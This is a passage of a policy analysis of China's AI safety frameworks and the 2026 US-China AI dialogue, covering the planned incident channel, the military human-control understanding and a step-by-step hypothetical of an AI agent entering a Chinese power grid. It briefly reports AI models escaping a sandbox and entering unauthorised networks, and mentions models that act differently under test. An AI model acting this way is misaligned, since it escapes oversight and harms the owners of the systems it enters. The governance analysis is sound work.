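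It is also a mistake to dismiss all such texts as propaganda. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and TC260 went on to write standards for Chinese companies. The government also uses the framework in diplomacy. Both early versions came with official English translations, and when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman pointed to version 3.0, which had come out the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

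A reader can avoid both mistakes by asking who issued a text, how senior they are, whether anyone has to obey it and what happened next. In China the most senior bodies tend to issue vague texts, and the detailed ones tend to come from committees that cannot compel anyone. Neither kind means much alone, so a concern is more serious when it appears in a leader's speech and a technical document, and then in a binding rule. By July 2026, when Xi used the term in Shanghai, loss of control had appeared in both a speech and a technical document. The mandatory standard for agents could add the binding rule.

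Zhang and colleagues note that China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and they infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. The plan comes from a high level, but it also lists network data security, so the incidents it covers are not necessarily catastrophic. TC260's later guidelines on AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

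It also matters how highly a risk is ranked. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that advanced AI might escape control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, names misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because their triggers are not yet well understood, but still recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut systems down. The contributors were not speaking for their employers or for the Chinese government, but a foreign adviser would do well to expect this order of priorities in Beijing.

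### What companies and regulators do

Safety pledges have been a poor guide to which Chinese companies test for dangerous abilities. The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fulfilled them by 2025. DeepSeek did not sign the July 2025 pledge, but it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills. It has not published the results, so outsiders can't check them. The state-affiliated academy CAICT is more open about cyber misuse. In November 2025 it reported on 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk, based partly on how often non-professionals could get complete attack code.

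Open releases conflict with TC260's recommendations for circuit breakers and one-click control, which work only while a company runs the model on its own servers, not on copies that others have downloaded. Version 2.0 acknowledges that open models are easier to misuse, but it recommends only stronger assessment of the flaws that spread from them.

Chinese developers argue that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models after more restricted American models proved less useful. But in August 2026 another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escaped a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese models can therefore fail in the same way as American ones. Some companies have since become more careful. Headlines in Concordia AI's autumn newsletters mention a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's use in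 cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance.

Enforcement has focused on controlling content, the Party's older priority. Sheehan and Singer judge that the government gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice. The CAC could show that loss of control is now a priority in practice by adding it to the compulsory tests and delaying a popular Chinese model that failed.

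## The 2026 US-China dialogue and the incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. By early December, officials had held only one confirmed round of talks, as part of a trade negotiation, and there was no sign that the channel was working.

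### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ranked the talks among the three "most important achievements" of the visit and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks. The talks took about eighteen weeks to begin.

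The US and China had disagreed over what to discuss and when, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by 최 in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. By 21 July they were planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chen (2026) described the planned meeting as the first official US–China talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office, in the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

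AI turned out to be one of several subjects when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives it a single sentence, despite the headline. China's commerce ministry called the talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism.

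According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, using the trade teams was practical because they already met often and had a stable line to each other, but AI talks run this way would probably lean towards export controls. In New York, however, Bessent kept chip controls out of the talks and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, the presidents had agreed to the idea in Washington.

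The table compares what each side said. For Washington, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. For Shenzhen, the sources are The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

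| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Talks on "AI protocols", aimed at keeping powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | A "constructive exchange" on AI, and agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue |
| New York, 20 September | A proposal to alert each other to AI incidents | "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
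| Shenzhen, 19 November | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Bessent, the next day) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list of outcomes uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This reply politely avoids adopting the term. The term could also mislead people outside the talks, because Trump uses it for AI in general, whereas the British bill to ban superintelligence defines it as a system that can get round or disable the authorities responsible for it. An MP whom ControlAI has briefed could easily think that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was about such systems.

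In September the two governments also emphasised different dangers. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents would use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent's list of possible subjects included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. By November, Xi was telling Trump that AI had to remain under human control, though Chinese officials in Geneva had treated loss of control as an academic worry.

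Trump also set limits after the Washington summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", and he said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up". An incident channel doesn't require a slowdown, but each government would have to share some information about what its companies' models have done.

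### The military understanding

Bessent told CNBC about the military understanding the day after the presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In Xinhua's account, Xi's remark about human control covers all AI and doesn't mention the military. The agreement is therefore publicly known only from the US description. Biden and Xi's sentence on nuclear weapons, from their 2024 meeting in Lima, was also vague, but both governments published it.

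Bessent's description also changed. He said first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. If a general ordered an air campaign and an AI system then chose each target alone, that would satisfy the last version, because a person started the operation, but not the first. Whether it would satisfy the second depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action.

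TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he supports the understanding because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. But he said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios would show which of Bessent's three versions the two militaries could follow.

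Trump described the results more loosely. He told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. It is unclear from either phrase what a company or an army would have to do.

### Did the November round take place?

The US-China AI talks due in November 2026 probably did not take place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). People briefed on the preparations expected AI discussions around the Shenzhen summit to cover safeguards against misuse, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. There seems to be no English-language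 report of a separate round afterwards. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the talks, since the Chinese text promised only an "exchange" in November.

Trade bodies set up through the same summits have been easier to follow. The Board of Trade, agreed in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day. Both governments would also have had reason to publicise a completed round on AI.

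The evidence on the channel is firmer. In mid-November it was not yet operational, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA. The people Daily Sabah quotes said communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, but they did not say what was delaying the channel. A month earlier, according to 최, negotiators had hoped to have a basic framework ready before the Shenzhen meeting and fill in the details later. They were also considering a permanent body that would include researchers and people from industry. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither. The presidents' next chance to announce something is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

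### A hotline and a pledge that failed

During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line between the two militaries, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears the same could happen to an AI hotline in a politically sensitive case. The equipment was in place, so the problem was that nobody in Beijing was both obliged and permitted to pick up. The two militaries have since agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but no text had appeared by the end of the Washington summit.

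In the short-lived 2015 pledge on cyber theft, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets, so whether it had broken the pledge depended on what its officials knew and intended. Investigators can often trace a break-in to a group of hackers, but they can rarely prove knowledge or intent to the satisfaction of the accused government. A rule about AI incidents would work better if it required a warning based on what the system did, whether or not anyone meant harm.

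### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a practice network on a Friday evening in California. A configuration mistake has left the test machine connected to the internet, much as happened at Anthropic. At six o'clock the agent finds a flaw in a Guangdong power company's software and enters the network that controls its substations, but changes nothing. The American company's engineers notice at ten, when it is one in the morning in Washington and two on Saturday afternoon in Beijing.

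The American government can't warn anyone about the incident unless it knows about it, and the engineers might simply disconnect the machine without reporting anything. No federal law requires the company to report the incident, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The industry's agreement with the White House obliges companies to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. A White House task force is working on reporting mechanisms, but it isn't a regulator. California's law may not help, since it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

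The Chinese government would have a similar problem if the agent were Chinese. It has much more power over its companies, but, as Delo points out, many of the people who could understand the logs work in research institutes that can't demand them. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they already struggle for trust abroad.

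If the American company does report the break-in, officials have to decide whether it counts as an incident, because the public texts don't define the term. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Officials would argue over whether a definition based on loss of control covers the Guangdong case, because the agent was doing its assigned task and only got the target wrong. The case would clearly count if the definition referred to an AI system entering a computer network without the owner's permission.

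A definition also has to settle which government gives the warning. Bessent spoke of each side reporting serious incidents involving "its" models. That is clear when an American company runs an American model on American computers, but Chinese open models run all over the world. In October researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent trying to get information from a map app. Tencent replied, according to AFP, that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. So a model's developer and the company testing it may be different, and could be in different countries. The simplest rule would be for the government with authority over whoever runs the system to give the warning, because it can order them to stop.

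The threshold determines which incidents are serious enough to report. If it requires damage, the Guangdong break-in would not count, and Washington could stay silent until a substation failed. If every unauthorised entry counts, the important warning may arrive among many trivial ones. Governments could instead list sensitive targets, such as power grids, hospitals and military networks, and require a report of any unauthorised entry into them. That avoids both problems here, because the company knows within minutes whose network its agent entered but may need days to find out what the agent did there. Governments may dislike writing such a list, because the other side would learn what they most want to protect.

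Chan suggests avoiding this negotiation at first. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he proposes "selective sharing", in which each side passes on limited information about incidents that worry it, starting with what is already public. That would let officials get used to the channel before anything depends on it, but it would not have obliged anyone to send a message that Friday night.

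As long as contact depends on senior officials, the American company's report has to go up to Bessent, or someone of his rank, and then across to He Lifeng's office. Both men have the authority to calm a crisis, but they also run the trade talks, and neither is a specialist in AI. The American testing centre in the Commerce Department knows more, but its annual budget is only $15 million, against nearly $90 million for Britain's institute, according to Delo. Two permanent desks would be faster. The agencies that already handle cyber incidents, CISA in the United States and CNCERT in China, could staff them with duty officers who may send and acknowledge a warning without asking a minister. Given what happened in 2023, letting officers acknowledge warnings is probably more important than letting them send them.

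Before the talks began, Asia Society warned that the presidents' endorsement would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there were agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. The Guangdong case illustrates the difference, because every step so far requires someone below the presidents to make a decision that the presidents have not delegated.

Engineers at the power company now need to check the warning. The Americans can send the internet addresses the agent used, the times it entered and the accounts it took over, and the engineers can compare these with their own records. A match proves that the Americans know about the break-in, but not that it was an accident, because an intelligence agency caught spying could send the same message.

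The company's full test records would be better evidence, but they could contain trade secrets, and Trump has said he doesn't want to open American AI up to China. A cryptographic method that Anthropic has used for software flaws would partly solve this. The company could send a digital fingerprint of its records at once and show the records later to an examiner both governments accept, who could confirm that nobody had altered them. In the meantime, the engineers can watch whether the intrusion stops when the Americans say they have stopped it. If it does, that is only weak evidence about motive, but it is strong evidence that the sender controls the system, which matters more to a power company dealing with an intrusion.

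Finally, the two governments need to agree in advance on what each will do after a warning. The American government could promise that the company will shut down the agent and all its copies, preserve the records and describe the flaw it used so that the power company can fix it. China could promise to acknowledge the message, disconnect the affected network and hold off on retaliation or public accusations for, say, 48 hours while it investigates. Without such promises, a warning might make matters worse, because Chinese officials would learn that an American system had been inside their grid and would have to guess what would happen next.

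Christopher LaRoche supports a hotline, citing the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But he argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In a real case in June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The incident ended harmlessly, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individuals. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack.

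### Thirteen people rate twelve topics

Jay Kimmel's poll, published shortly before the Washington summit, is the most direct evidence of what experienced people expect from the talks. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six other people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took the subjects from the study by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues and from news about the planned dialogue.

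The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance: nuclear risk, where the two governments had already reached an agreement, and using new models to repair open-source software. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software repairs, but the repairs would also require close cooperation. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about almost everything and also saw the subjects as more urgent.

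When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

- the risk that AI models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosives
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Three of the four involve non-state actors, and Kimmel suggests starting with those. A working group would first exchange information that is easy to share and later move on to technical cooperation. Loss of control is not among the top four, although it was the topic the Americans most wanted to discuss in Geneva.

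With so few participants, a single answer can change a result. If one former official had given a subject a 5 instead of a 2, the average of the seven would have risen by more than 0.4 on a four-point range. People who think like Kimmel may also be overrepresented, since he recruited mostly from his own contacts. The former officials were all American, but feasibility depends as much on Beijing as on Washington, and a Chinese official could have told him which subjects Beijing refuses to discuss. The broad contrast between the two groups is believable because it holds for almost every subject, but the order of subjects within each group is much less certain.

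The former officials had also seen dialogues end for reasons unrelated to their subject. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the climate talks. It had also pulled back from contacts after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese jet and after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy. Kimmel adds that both governments can have reasons to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue fills a gap in a summit document, makes a country look responsible and can delay binding rules. He also thinks that China, while it is behind, is reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control depends on, and points out that it is racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits first.

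These are good reasons for doubt, though the former officials may be generalising from disputes unlike this one. Neither side can protect itself from a runaway agent or a terrorist's pathogen by holding out for better terms. The unofficial participants may have judged the problem more solvable because it is urgent. Events since the poll fit the pessimists' view slightly better. The presidents agreed to an incident channel within weeks, but officials still couldn't use it two months later.

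### Chinese proposals and conditions

In essays published around Trump's visit in May, three scholars, none of whom speaks for the Chinese government, described what China might accept. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked for narrow projects where both countries clearly share a risk. Her examples include exchanges on how to test models, scenario exercises run jointly or in parallel, work on terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Parallel exercises are useful when trust is low because the two countries can run the same scenario separately and compare conclusions without revealing how they reached them.

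Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on what the presidents agreed in Lima. He wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle, and China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on specific red lines for its use there. This would address the weakness in the Lima principle, which covers the decision to launch but not the computer warning that may lead to it. His long list of civilian subjects, from loss of control over AI agents to employment and climate change, would quickly fill an agenda that Xiao wants to keep short.

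Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set the clearest conditions for cooperation. She says it must be reciprocal, without China "being folded passively" into risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States defines alone. It must also be limited to high-risk subjects, so that security doesn't become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and it must leave room for developing countries. In the Guangdong case, reciprocity would mean that China must help define what counts as an incident, and that Washington could expect warnings from Beijing too.

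American policy in November strained the other two conditions. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times had reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its controls anyway.

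### The American argument over talking

American supporters of the talks mostly appeal to self-interest. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Matt Sheehan expects something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. At the Brookings event covered by China Daily, he said technical exchanges could improve safety on both sides without binding either. For instance, the two sides could compare how to build test environments that a model can't escape, which would have prevented the Guangdong break-in, or how to examine a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

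James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model at the same event, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data a treaty would need. He would work on standards, principles and guidelines instead. Chan also considers a grand bargain very unlikely, but he thinks official talks matter even when they achieve little, because Chinese institutions need approval from the top before they can engage. Chan thinks Trump has found it easier to allow the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

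Hawks reply that the greatest AI risk is China itself. As Kimmel summarises their case, China has little reason to concede anything and gains from long negotiations that leave things as they are. It may sign texts but define their terms differently, and it has been slow to enforce earlier promises on cyber and trade. Its companies also train models on the output of American ones and release powerful open-weight models that nobody can recall. Bessent, who runs the dialogue for the United States, shares part of this view. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he said that dangerous Chinese models were behind AI cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

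This is a strong case against an agreement to slow down, because a country that cheated would gain a great deal and might not be caught. It is weaker against an incident channel, because if China never sends a warning, the United States is no worse off and can still use the channel to explain its own accidents. The fear that talks will delay tougher policy also looks exaggerated after November, when the administration tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met. A channel still has risks, since a message may reveal a flaw or show how well one side monitors its companies, and a false message could give an attacker more time.

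Kimmel's answer to the hawks is to keep export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them, and to accept that the two governments will never agree on censorship. Keeping export controls separate is difficult under the 2026 arrangement because Bessent and He conduct both the economic talks and the AI dialogue. A quarrel over chips or tariffs would directly involve the people responsible for the incident channel. They kept the subjects apart in New York, but they may not be able to if trade relations worsen.

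### How much the unofficial experts contributed

Much of the official agenda resembles what experts had proposed. Xiao asked for a way to communicate about AI incidents four months before Bessent suggested one to He. She also proposed exchanges on testing, and for November Bessent hoped to share "best practices" for evaluating models before release. The experts also had chances to pass such ideas on. On 25 August, less than four weeks before the New York talks, Chinese officials and think tanks met in Beijing with an American group that included the Asia Society for a Track 1.5 dialogue that covered AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

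None of this shows that Bessent got the idea from them. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 an official could have thought of one for AI independently. His emphasis in May on keeping powerful models from non-state actors is easier to trace to Mythos, which had alarmed both governments the month before. In September Kimmel was still urging the two governments to consult outside experts, which suggests that those experts had not been shaping the talks. He proposed a public request for comments, like the one Washington had issued on the Board of Trade, asking which safety efforts would be less successful without the other country's government.

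If Chinese experts influenced the outcome, they most likely did so by helping China agree quickly. Chinese scholars had already described an incident channel as serving China's interests, so He's team didn't have to treat Bessent's proposal as an American idea, and the presidents could endorse it within days. The experts have had less success with the more laborious parts of their advice. Xiao wanted the two sides to compare their terms and rehearse scenarios. Doing so before the summit would have shown negotiators that they had not decided what counted as an incident or who would answer a call.
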